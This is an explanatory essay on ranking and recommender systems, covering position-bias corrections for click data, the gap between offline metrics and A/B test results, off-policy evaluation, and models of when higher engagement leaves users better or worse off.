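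Joachims and colleagues tested their method on the live search engine for scientific articles, training on three weeks of clicks. They mixed the results of two rankers on one page and counted which ranker's results got more clicks. Compared with the search engine's hand-tuned ranker, the weighted model got more clicks on 87 queries and fewer on 48, with 83 ties. Compared with the same kind of model trained without the weighting, it got more on 95 and fewer on 60, with 102 ties. This is good evidence that the correction helped there, although the model was simple and linear and the site was small, with about 5,400 clicks in the main training set.

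The same experiments suggest that propensities don't have to be exact. In simulations, overestimating small propensities still gave better rankings than ignoring position, but underestimating them could harm the rankings because it produced overly large weights.

### The test on Baidu's search log

For years researchers mostly tested such corrections on simulated clicks. In 2022 Lixin Zou and colleagues released a log of 1.2 billion visits to Baidu, a Chinese search engine, together with expert ratings of nearly 400,000 query-result pairs. None of the four corrections they tried was clearly better overall than training on raw clicks.

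*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports several problems with that first comparison. A random ordering of the results scored higher than every model tested. The propensities for one method came from a software library instead of from Baidu's data. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, trained on 1.8 million visits and tuned every method separately.

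The table gives their scores on the experts' ratings, using inputs from a language model trained on the clicks. The measure, DCG, gives credit for highly rated results in the top ten, with more for those near the top.

| Training loss | Raw clicks | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | Inverse propensity 7.44, two-tower 7.64, expectation-maximisation 7.66 |
| Listwise | 7.84 | Inverse propensity 7.89, dual learning 7.89 |
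| LambdaRank, based on pairs | 8.23 | Pairwise correction 8.22 |

Changing the loss function made far more difference than correcting for position. Random order scored 6.69, and BM25, an old formula that mainly counts matching words, scored 9.54. BM25 beat every model trained on clicks, including those that received the BM25 score as an input.

The corrections did improve click prediction. With the same inputs, the two-tower model reduced the log loss from 0.221 to 0.213. But a model given an item's position can predict clicks better without estimating the item's relevance any better. Both rows of scores in the earlier table, for instance, predict the clicks on A and B perfectly.

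When the team trained whole language models with the corrections, the results varied more. The two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46. With a listwise loss, training on raw clicks scored 8.48, higher than dual learning (7.80) or inverse propensity weighting (7.45).

A lack of position bias cannot explain this, because four ways of estimating the bias on the Baidu data gave similar answers, all with a steep fall from the top of the page. Hager and colleagues offer several other explanations. The models trained on results that had reached the first page, whereas the experts also rated results from much further down, which were probably less relevant. Only about 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranking was also strong, which leaves little room for a new model to improve on it.

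Experts and users may also disagree about what is relevant. Someone who searches for a footballer's name on the night of a match may want the score, while an expert gives the highest rating to a biography. A perfect correction for position would then recover what users prefer and still score badly against the experts' ratings. The Baidu study is therefore strong evidence that, at least on this log, these corrections do not reliably produce rankings that experts prefer. It is weaker evidence about whether they predict what users would click if the results were reordered, which only a live test or randomised data could settle. The study recommends judging each method on the task it was designed for.

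### Newer methods

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, blame the examination model. In their part of the Baidu data, about two thirds of the visits with clicks had exactly one, and only 1.2% had more than two. A person who has found an answer stops clicking, so good results further down look like failures. Their model adds a factor for the whole page:

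P(click) = P(looked at) × P(relevant) × P(the page gets clicks)

Pages with many good results are more likely to get a click, so the method gives each click on them less weight. The scores on expert labels are measured in nDCG, which is DCG divided by its best possible value.

| Method | nDCG for the top ten |
|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.4948 |
| Inverse propensity by position | 0.4925 |
| Dual learning by position | 0.4952 |
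| Page factor only | 0.4990 |
| Page factor and position | 0.5020 |

The full method improved on raw clicks by about 1.5%. The page factor alone did better than either position correction alone, which suggests that satisfied users who stop clicking distort this log at least as much as position does. The gains came mainly from rare queries, and on frequent queries the method did no better than most of the others. The results confirm that correcting for position alone helps little on Baidu, but they also suggest that modelling users' behaviour better can help somewhat.

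The correction also assumes that everyone looks at a given position equally often, which may not hold. Suppose half of all users look at position 2 on 20% of pages and the other half on 60%, so the average is 40%. When they look at B, the first group clicks it 5% of the time and the second 25%, for an average of 15%. On 10,000 pages with B in position 2, the groups produce 50 and 750 clicks. Dividing all 800 by 0.4 gives a click rate of 20%, which is too high. Dividing each group's clicks by its own propensity gives 250 + 1,250 = 1,500, or the correct 15%. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) develops propensities that depend on the user. The paper had to test them on simulated clicks because the Baidu data contain no information about who was searching.

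*RewardRank* (Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to predict from a whole ordered list whether the user will click on anything, without using a formula for position. A second network then learns to produce the order with the highest predicted chance of a click. The method can learn, for example, that five nearly identical laptop bags attract fewer clicks than a mixture. The paper reports the best results so far on Baidu's expert labels, after training on real clicks from Baidu users.

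But ten results can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and for most queries the log contains only one. The first network has to estimate the rest, and the second will tend to pick orders that the first has overestimated. Bhatt and colleagues add a correction for this. They used a click model and a language model acting as a shopper to test how users would respond to new orders, so the high scores in those tests depend on how closely the two models' behaviour matches that of real users.

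Corrections can also make ordinary predictions worse. Kang and colleagues compared methods on three sets of ratings and found that a recent one, based on doubly robust estimation, had smaller errors than standard training when tested on randomly chosen items, but larger errors when tested on items that users had come across in the normal way. Weighting gives unusual cases more influence on the model, and gives less to the kind of item people usually choose. The team's own method, BPL, is meant to do well on both tests by also learning from the predictions of an uncorrected model. A new ranking system will show neither a random selection nor exactly what the old one showed, so good results on one of these tests are not enough to choose a model.

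### What a perfect correction recovers

With correct propensities, a suitable model and plenty of random traffic, a service could learn how often people would click on any item in any position. This would close the gap between logged and counterfactual responses. The weights do not reduce the gap between a response and what the person wants, because a click at position 2 counts as 2.5 clicks whether the person regretted it or found exactly the right page.

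Suppose B is an article with a misleading headline, and the old system put it second because an editor had written a rule against such headlines. The correction would treat the rule as one more source of position bias. It would correctly estimate that 15% of the people who look at B click on it, compared with 10% for A. A model that ranked articles by these rates would move B back to the top.

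## What does offline accuracy show about a model in use?

Companies build far more ranking models than they can test on users. An A/B test usually takes weeks, requires a production-ready model, and can lose sales or annoy people if the model is bad. Engineers therefore start with offline evaluation, which compares models on stored logs. They train each model on part of the log and measure how well it predicts the rest.

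The held-out logs contain only users' responses to the old system's choices, so the model with higher offline accuracy can be the worse one to launch.

### Three measures of fit

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures whether a model scores clicked impressions above unclicked ones. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a random clicked and a random unclicked impression, and ties count as half, then

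AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that predicts twice the true click rate for every item can still score well.

Normalised log loss measures whether the probabilities are right. It is the normalised entropy that Meta uses, with q as the overall click rate:

normalised log loss = average log loss / [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

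Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting q. The division makes logs with different click rates easier to compare, because plain log loss is low whenever clicks are rare.

NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, measures whether the items people chose are near the top of each list. If the item in place i has relevance rel_i, then

DCG = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1)

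NDCG multiplies each item's relevance by a weight that depends on its position, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest value that any order of the same items could reach. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes tests in which the listing a guest booked has a relevance of 1 and every other listing has 0. A model that moves the booked listing from third place to second therefore raises the NDCG of that search from 0.5 to 0.63.

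### Scoring the log of items A and B

In the earlier example, 10% of the people who look at item A click on it, compared with 15% for B. Only 40% look at the second position, and the old system put A first on 9,000 of 10,000 pages. The log has 1,630 clicks and 18,370 impressions without a click. A has 57.7% of the clicks and 49.3% of the non-clicks, so a model that ranks A above B has an AUC of

½ + ½ × (0.577 − 0.493) = 0.542

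The correct order, B above A, scores 0.458, which is worse than guessing. The table also includes models that take the position of each impression as input.

| Information used | Predicted click rates | AUC | Normalised log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item, from raw clicks | A 9.4%, B 6.9% | 0.542 | 0.996 |
| Item, true rates among people who look | A 10%, B 15% | 0.458 | 1.052 |
| Position only | First 10.5%, second 5.8% | 0.578 | 0.987 |
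| Item and position | A 10% or 4%, B 15% or 6% | 0.589 | 0.984 |

NDCG is also higher for the wrong order. If no page had clicks on both items, always putting A first would score 0.84, compared with 0.79 for always putting B first.

In live use, the model with the lower AUC would get more clicks. It always shows B first, which would get 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19 clicks per page, 17% more than the old system's 0.163. The model with the higher AUC always shows A first, which would get 0.16, slightly fewer than the old system.

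The position-only model beats both item models but can't choose between items. Candidates have no position until the service ranks them, so the model would give them all the same score. Aouali and colleagues point out that the best predictors of a click, such as how active a user is or how visible the recommendations are on the page, often can't distinguish between items either. Suppose two users see the same number of impressions, and one clicks on 20% of them and the other on 2%. A model that uses only these two averages has an AUC of 0.73 but can't rank items for either user. Calculating AUC separately for each user reveals this, because the model then scores 0.5.

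Adding position to the item models makes the offline test select the right model in this example. The full model in the last row scores 0.589, while a model that also uses position but favours A in both positions scores 0.568. The test can separate the two models because B was on top of 1,000 pages, which would have been impossible if A had always been first.

### Leaks, samples and weak baselines

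Some offline tests don't even measure accurately how well a model fits the log. If engineers hold out random rows for testing, they may train a model on clicks from March and test it on clicks from January. The training data then includes which films became popular after the test clicks. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) found that models trained this way recommend items that did not yet exist at the time of the test click. Holding out each user's last click does not solve the problem, because one person's last click may come a year before another's. The study recommends a single timeline for all users, so that a model is trained only on what happened before each test row.

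Researchers have also saved computing time by ranking the item a user chose against a small random sample instead of the whole catalogue, but this can change which model scores better. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items and the test counts how often the chosen item is in the top ten. Model X ranks that item 5th half the time and 5,000th the other half. Model Y always ranks it 500th. On the full catalogue, X succeeds half the time and Y never does. Against 100 random items, X still succeeds half the time, but Y succeeds about 97% of the time, because on average only five of the sampled items score higher than the chosen one. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) note in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* that several studies advise against sampled measures for this reason.

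A new model can also look good because researchers did not properly tune the models they compared it with. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) reviews the evidence on this and related problems. The same simple algorithm can give different results in different software packages. Random starting values can also affect the results, yet most studies report a single run. Sometimes this variation is larger than the improvement a study claims. Language models may also have memorised common test datasets.

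Said and colleagues' main objection would remain even if researchers fixed all of this. The tests give a model credit for finding the item the user happened to find in the past, but not for finding a better one. Suppose someone clicked on a hit song because it was on the homepage. A model that suggests an obscure album the person would have loved scores zero, while one that copies the old homepage gets full marks. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) similarly argues that because a live click-through rate depends on what the service shows, an offline test meant to predict it should also use records of what a service showed and how people responded.

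### Estimating clicks for a ranking that users have not seen

Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate what a new ranking would have earned from a log that another system produced. The usual method is a form of propensity weighting:

V = (1/n) Σ r_i × π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i)

Here x_i is the user and the circumstances, a_i is what the old system showed, and r_i is the reward, such as the number of clicks. The ratio compares how likely the two systems were to show a_i.

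Suppose the old system ordered A and B at random on each page, with a 90% chance of putting A first. For a system that always puts B first, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 for the 1,000 pages with B on top and zero for the rest. The 1,000 pages had 190 clicks, so the estimate is 190 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.19 clicks per page, which is correct. This calculation does not require knowing how many people look at the second position.

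The estimate relied on just 190 of the 1,630 clicks. A typical chance variation of 14 clicks would move it by 0.014. If the old system had put B first on only about 10 pages, the log would contain about two usable clicks, each adding 0.1 to the estimate, and the typical error would be 0.14. If the old system had never put B first, the log would contain no usable clicks to reweight. Many ranking systems are close to this extreme because they sort by score, so the same user at the same moment would nearly always get the same list.

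Jeunen and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by showing that DCG can be an off-policy estimate. They multiply each click by the chance that people look at the item's new position, divided by the chance that they looked at its old one, rather than comparing the chances of whole lists. A click on B in second place again counts as 2.5 if B moves to first, and a click on A in first place counts as 0.4 if A moves to second. The estimate for always putting B first is then 1,900 weighted clicks, or 0.19 per page, and the estimate for always putting A first is 0.16 per page. Both estimates are correct, and they use the clicks from all 10,000 pages.

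This method needs a reliable figure for the attention each position gets. It assumes that the examination model is correct and that people's response to an item does not depend on its neighbours or on earlier visits. The standard DCG formula also assumes that the second position gets 63% as much attention as the first, but in this example it gets 40%.

Normalising DCG can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model gets 1 click from each of two users, while a second model gets 0 from the first user and 2.5 from the other. The most that any model could get is 1 click from the first user and 2.5 from the other. The second model is better, because it averages 1.25 clicks per user and the first averages 1. But dividing each user's clicks by that user's maximum before averaging gives the first model 0.7 and the second 0.5. Jeunen and colleagues therefore recommend DCG without the normalisation.

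The ratio method fails on long lists even when the old system is random, because any particular list is so unlikely. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Criteo, an advertising company. The cap on the ratios had to be under 100 to keep the random error below the 1% improvement that Criteo wanted to detect, but over 10²³ to guarantee that the error from capping stayed below 1%.

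Capping also does the most harm where a new system differs most from the old one. It shrinks the largest ratios, and these belong to the items that the new system shows much more often. Gilotte and colleagues illustrate this with a shop where registered customers make up 10% of visits. A new system raises their average value from 10 to 12 and leaves everyone else's at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping keeps only 70% of the weight for registered customers, rescaling the total gives

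(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 1.8

and a real improvement looks like a loss. Rescaling each group of customers separately gives the correct 2.1.

### How offline results compare with live tests

Gilotte and colleagues then checked four versions of the method against 39 A/B tests at Criteo, which together covered a few hundred billion recommendations.

| Treatment of the capped ratios | Correlation with live gains | Predicted gains that were real | Real gains missed |
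|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One rescaling for all the data | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Separate rescaling for groups of similar visits | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Separate rescaling for each visit | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The uncertainty is large enough that the last two rows may not differ. Even a correlation of 0.49 means that the offline estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in live gains. Gilotte and colleagues care most about the last column, because a good model that looks bad offline may never be tested, while a bad model that looks good will soon fail its A/B test.

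Amazon had much better results with simpler measures. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of ranking models by mixing each pair's results on the same page and counting purchases. The best versions of NDCG, which used actual purchases as the label, correctly predicted which model would sell more units for 94% of the pairs, and for 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically reliable difference. When the label was instead an estimated probability of purchase, corrected for position bias, agreement on all the pairs fell to between 71% and 75%. The researchers did not test the correction separately, so it may not have caused the drop. Actual purchases were also closer to the outcome being predicted, the number of units sold.

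Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, also found that offline results predict some user actions better than others. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), an offline measure similar to AUC was "extremely predictive" of clicks in past A/B tests, but the company had difficulty predicting how often people would save an image. Saves were its main measure of success, so it used offline results only as a rough check.

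Outcomes that seem closely related can move in opposite directions. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports an experiment at the online retailer OTTO with five versions of a recommender and 26.5 million impressions. Recall@20 is the share of the items a user went on to choose that the model had ranked in its top 20. Versions with a higher Recall@20 got more clicks and sold more units overall, but had a lower conversion rate. The statistical results are strong because there were so many impressions, but the experiment covered only five values of the metric, and other differences between the versions could explain part of the pattern.

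How closely offline accuracy tracks revenue also depends on the stage of the system. In *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024), a linear fit on NDCG at an early stage explained 31.5% of the variation in revenue gains (R² = 0.315). The relationship was generally stronger at a later stage. An early model only supplies candidates, and later models can discard the better ones it adds.

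Jeunen and colleagues tested their version of DCG at ShareChat, a social media company, during a week-long experiment with more than 40 million users. In the main feed, the correlation between daily DCG and daily results for the new ranking was 0.91 for deliberate actions such as likes, but 0.17 for passive ones such as watching to the end. In a second feed of related videos, the figures were 0.49 and 0.88. Each correlation rests on only a few daily values. The offline measures also showed an improvement in all 20 cases the team examined, which covered four types of response on five days. But the team had chosen cases where the new system was already known to be better, so a measure that always scored the new system higher would also have been right in all 20.

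*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of published work, found that in most studies that tested models both offline and with users, the model with the best offline accuracy was not the most successful with users. It cites eight such studies, and three in which offline results predicted success with users well. The simulations in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) suggest one reason. Across eleven recommenders and six artificial environments, models with better offline scores performed better in simulated use, but each offline gain brought a smaller improvement than the last. The best model would then be hardest to pick out when all the candidates are good, as they usually are when companies compare models.

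Some companies can judge how far to trust their offline measure from its past record. Airbnb engineers expect a 0.3% rise in NDCG to lead to a reliable increase in bookings, according to *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023). Making the existing network 50% larger would raise NDCG by only 0.05% to 0.1%. A food delivery company found that offline gains from two earlier rankers had consistently led to live gains. Partly for this reason, it ran three more A/B tests, which *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes. The rate at which customers tried new merchants rose in all three, by 5.5%, 0.45% and 1.31%. Advertising revenue fell in two of them, which the offline tests had not been designed to predict. The researchers attribute the fall to the advertising system, which still used a variant of the old ranker.

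IKEA saw the opposite in product search. In *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com* (Agapaki and Gill, 2026), a new model raised the share of top-ten results in the right product category from 73.4% to 76.0% on 100 real searches. A two-week A/B test found no significant difference in clicks or in products added to the basket. Agapaki and Gill point out that many searchers click on nothing, whatever the ranking. But their figures come from popular searches, and the test covered only searches of three or more words. A simpler explanation is that the offline gain was narrow, since the share of relevant products that reached the top ten stayed at 41.2%. The test may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

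These studies differ too much to average their correlations, and selection affects all of them. Companies rarely A/B test a model that did badly offline, which narrows the range of scores and tends to weaken the correlation. But they are also more likely to write about launches that went well. The evidence supports using offline measures to choose which models to test if the service has compared those measures with its own past experiments. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026), a study of a shopping site, uses NDCG this way and bases its conclusions about users' behaviour on the A/B test alone.

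### Netflix's estimates of what each row adds

Off-policy methods work better when the change is small and the service has deliberately recorded some random choices. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Beyond Raw Engagement*. Netflix's homepage shows rows of titles, some of which staff put together by hand. The number of plays a row gets is a poor measure of what it contributes, because another row would take its place if Netflix removed it. If a comedy row gets 30 plays per 1,000 visits and its replacement would get 25, the comedy row adds 5. Guo and colleagues call this difference incrementality.

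For single-stage systems, they estimate it by using the same log to compare the existing policy with an otherwise identical one that can't choose the item in question and takes its second choice instead. The log contains random choices with known probabilities, so propensity weighting can estimate the engagement under each policy.

Netflix's full system has several stages, and simulating all of them without a given row would be expensive. Guo and colleagues therefore split the calculation:

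incrementality = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is how much engagement the row adds when it is eligible to appear, and universality is the probability that it is eligible. A row that adds 10 plays per 1,000 eligible visits, but is eligible for 2% of all visits, contributes 0.2 plays per 1,000 visits overall. A row that adds 1 play per 1,000 eligible visits and is eligible for 80% contributes 0.8, although people who see the first row may value it more.

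The researchers checked the estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows and measured the loss of engagement. The R² was 0.82, far higher than most figures from other companies. This is strong evidence that the method works for rows, but removing one row changes the homepage much less than replacing the ranking model would. The team also tried several estimators before choosing one, so if the same 11 tests guided the choice, the R² is somewhat too high.

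Engineers have also used the estimates to find faults. When one title's incrementality suddenly fell while similar titles stayed steady, they found that the system was assigning some of its positive training labels wrongly. With a raw count, they could not have told as easily whether the title or the model was responsible.

### When an A/B test picks the wrong model

Live tests have random error too, and under some conditions they can choose worse than an offline estimate. In one set of 10,000 simulated trials by Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), comparing the average results of two groups of users picked the worse algorithm 27.5% of the time. An off-policy comparison that used data from only one of the algorithms picked it 9% of the time. Their paper, *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, explains this with the formula for the variance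 of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The two groups in an A/B test contain different people, so their errors are independent and the last term is zero. If each average has a typical error of 1, the difference has a typical error of 1.4. Offline, both estimates come from the same users. If those users happen to click a lot, both estimates are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each estimate has a typical error of 2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a typical error of only 0.6.

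The cancellation works best when the algorithms are similar, and it can't remove bias from wrong propensities or missing items. Konishi and colleagues' method still uses a live test. It applies off-policy estimates to the data from both groups of an A/B test, and in experiments based on real video recommendations it needed half as much data for the same error rate.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

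A company that announces a "better" ranking model could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It fits the log better | Higher accuracy than a well-tuned rival on later data, with the full set of candidates and several training runs |
| It predicts responses to new rankings | Accurate predictions for items or orders that the service chose at random, or off-policy estimates that have matched earlier live tests |
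| It raises engagement | An A/B test with enough users, on outcomes that the company chose beforehand |
| It benefits users | A comparison of randomly assigned groups on evidence of benefit other than engagement |

Each claim is closer than the last to what matters for users, but a later claim can be true of a model even when an earlier one is false. The model that ranks B above A fits the log worse than guessing, yet it would raise clicks by 17%. A poor offline score is therefore a weak reason to reject a model that differs greatly from the old system, and a small randomised trial may be worth running.

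A higher click rate in an A/B test shows that the new system caused more clicks, within the test's margin of error, but not that people are better off, because the test compares only the outcomes the company measured. The delivery company found that its new ranker led more people to try unfamiliar merchants, but it would need to know how the meals turned out to tell whether those people were glad they tried them.

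## When does more engagement mean a better-served user?

When an A/B test shows that a new ranking model makes people watch more, the company will usually conclude that they prefer the new feed. There are good reasons to take this revealed-preference argument seriously. Nobody forces people to open an app, and their choices reflect moods and tastes that they would struggle to explain in a survey. Watching also takes up their time, so they have more reason to be selective about it than about ticking "very satisfied". And a service that wastes people's time should eventually lose them to something better.

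Ranking by behaviour can also measurably benefit users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced much more consumer surplus than showing everyone the bestsellers, though the gains were uneven. Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price. Economists normally estimate it from people's choices, so it is a poor test of whether people choose things they later regret.

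Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when more engagement means a better-served user. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, not to earn advertising revenue, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour.

### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a user watches one video after another. Each video gives the forward-looking self an average value of v as long as it is interested, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, the forward-looking self stays interested with probability q. Otherwise, it gets nothing from any further videos.

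The impulsive self responds only to the video that has just played. The video appeals to it with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the forward-looking self takes over and leaves if it has had enough. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how sessions go on average.

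A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the forward-looking self has had enough, and its expected number of videos is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

Each of these videos is worth v − W more than the alternative. In the second part, only the impulsive self keeps the user watching. There is a first unwanted video with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which gives an expected number of

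p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

Each of these costs W and gives nothing in return. Adding the two parts together,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user does not open the app, so both quantities are zero. The table shows four feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
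| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a company tests the second and fourth feeds separately against the original. Sessions are 20% longer in both tests, but the second feed leaves users 20% worse off and the fourth leaves them 20% better off. If the company added more users to the tests, it could measure the increase in session length more precisely, but it still couldn't tell whether users were better or worse off.

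As the company makes the feed more moreish, the average session grows from 5 videos to 10. Once p passes 5/6, the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions is always worth nothing to the user.

### Chips, salad and padded tutorials

Moreish content can still be good for people. Suppose a more gripping style also makes each video more valuable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9, where the average session is 13.6 videos. Sessions keep getting longer as p rises, so longer sessions indicate higher utility only up to p = 0.5, after which they indicate lower utility.

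Engagement can also rise while utility falls when the impulsive self plays no part. Someone learning to fix a tap might watch five tutorials with v = 2 and q = 0.8, for a utility of 5. If the feed offers padded tutorials with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9 instead, the same person watches ten, for a utility of 3. Watching the padded tutorials is still a sensible choice because they are better than nothing.

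Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the feed with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than another available feed only if it is more moreish than the best feed or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

The result also suggests when engagement is safe to maximise, which is when nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. If p is never above α and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, maximising session length costs the user at most

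2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the session length under the feed that is best for the user. With α = β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most 0.61 out of a utility of about 5. In the authors' terms, such a feed is more like salad than chips. But the company sees only session lengths and not p, q or v, so it can't check the conditions from those alone.

They also consider a page where the user chooses the next video from several thumbnails. If each of d thumbnails has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^d. With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one thumbnail and 65% for ten. A longer menu also gives the forward-looking self better options, so the best length is a compromise. Maximising engagement tends to make the menu too long, but in one example a longer menu made the user choosier, so the user watched less and got more out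 of it.

### Assumptions about the feed and the user

The model treats items as independent draws from an unchanging supply, but real feeds put the strongest candidates first and adapt as the user watches. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the order makes little difference if a session uses only a tiny part of the platform's content. They also tried a version in which the value of videos fades gradually instead of stopping all at once, and the modelled user behaved in a broadly similar way.

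The assumption that users have foresight is more important. At p = 0.9, the unwanted part of a session averages nine videos, so a visit has a utility of 5 − 9 = −4. A user who foresees this stays away, but one who expects to watch only five videos each evening will watch 14 on average and regret it. The argument that bad services lose their users therefore depends on people knowing, or learning, that visits leave them worse off.

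*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how much foresight people need to steer a feed that adapts to them. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The deliberate self decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive self determines for how long. Suppose this listener, once started, plays the singer for 10 minutes but calm music for only 4. A service that maximises listening time will keep suggesting the singer unless the listener refuses those suggestions more than 60% of the time. Each refusal means giving up a song now in return for better suggestions later.

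Shirali proves that engaging selectively to steer future recommendations is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up with what suits the service. Users may have to look a long way ahead, but much less far if they can signal a lack of interest with a little effort, such as an extra click.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models temptation without dividing the user into two selves. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants, and a temptation value. People choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two, and the weights vary from person to person. Suppose someone weights them equally. A documentary with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 2 scores 4, and a gossip clip with 2 and 8 scores 5, so the person watches the clip. If the service removes the clip, the person watches the documentary, unless a game on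 the same phone scores 4.5. A service that offers only enriching items could therefore lose people to more tempting rivals, and its users might be no better off.

### Whose judgement should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's own. One objection is that this is paternalistic, because a company that adopted the rule would overrule what people do in favour of what it believes they would want on reflection. The forward-looking self can also be wrong. A tired nurse who watches silly videos for an hour might say afterwards that reading a novel would have been better, even though the videos were the right choice for that evening.

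*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that the standard for serving a user well comes from the user. It gives the example of a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the bags disappear quickly, the pantry orders more and bigger ones. A pantry that stuck to a few small bags would be following the owner's decision, not imposing someone else's idea of a healthy diet.

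Some researchers define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can measure true preferences. They also accept that quick, automatic choices are sometimes better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations. But they think a system may sometimes need to go against what users do. For example, people tend to explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy variety.

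This reply is convincing when people have made their own rule, such as by setting a time limit or turning on break reminders. It is much weaker when a company has to guess what someone would want on reflection, especially if the guess is profitable. Still, following clicks is not neutral, because in the model it lets the impulsive self decide what both selves see.

### Inferring value from several actions

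Companies record much more than session length, and some of that data can distinguish cases that session length can't. The feeds with p = 0.5 and q = 5/6 both averaged six videos, with five gaps between them. In the first feed, on average one of those gaps comes before a video that the forward-looking self does not want. If a break reminder appears in a random gap and returns control to that self, about one reminder in five will end the session in the first feed, and none will in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this kind of test, but caution that it relies on the designer being right about what a reminder does.

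Some actions also take more thought than others. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing fairly automatic actions, such as clicking, with more deliberate ones, such as reading to the end or commenting. If the two suggest different preferences, a service should be less confident that people want what they click on. But even the most deliberate logged action is partly automatic, so estimating what people would choose with full deliberation requires a psychological theory as well as data.

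Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, put a related idea into practice at Twitter. They borrowed from measurement theory, which social scientists use to infer things they can't observe, such as political ideology, from things they can. They treat value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 if not, and estimate

P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

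A ranking model could then aim for this probability instead of a hand-weighted sum of actions.

The log alone does not determine what V means, so the researchers must assume how one action, called the anchor, relates to value. They chose pressing Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody does this on a tweet they value. They also assumed that once someone has pressed it, the other actions leading up to it reveal nothing more about value.

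In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose people press the button on 2% of unwanted tweets and 1.4% of the tweets they click. Then 1.4/2 = 70% of clicked tweets were unwanted, and a click implies only a 30% chance that the person valued the tweet. This seems too low, and the mistake is using the 2% rate for clicked tweets. People often click to find out what a tweet is about, and they are more likely to press the button once they know. If they press it on 4% of the unwanted tweets they click, then only 1.4/4 = 35% of clicked tweets were unwanted, and the chance that the person valued the tweet is 65%.

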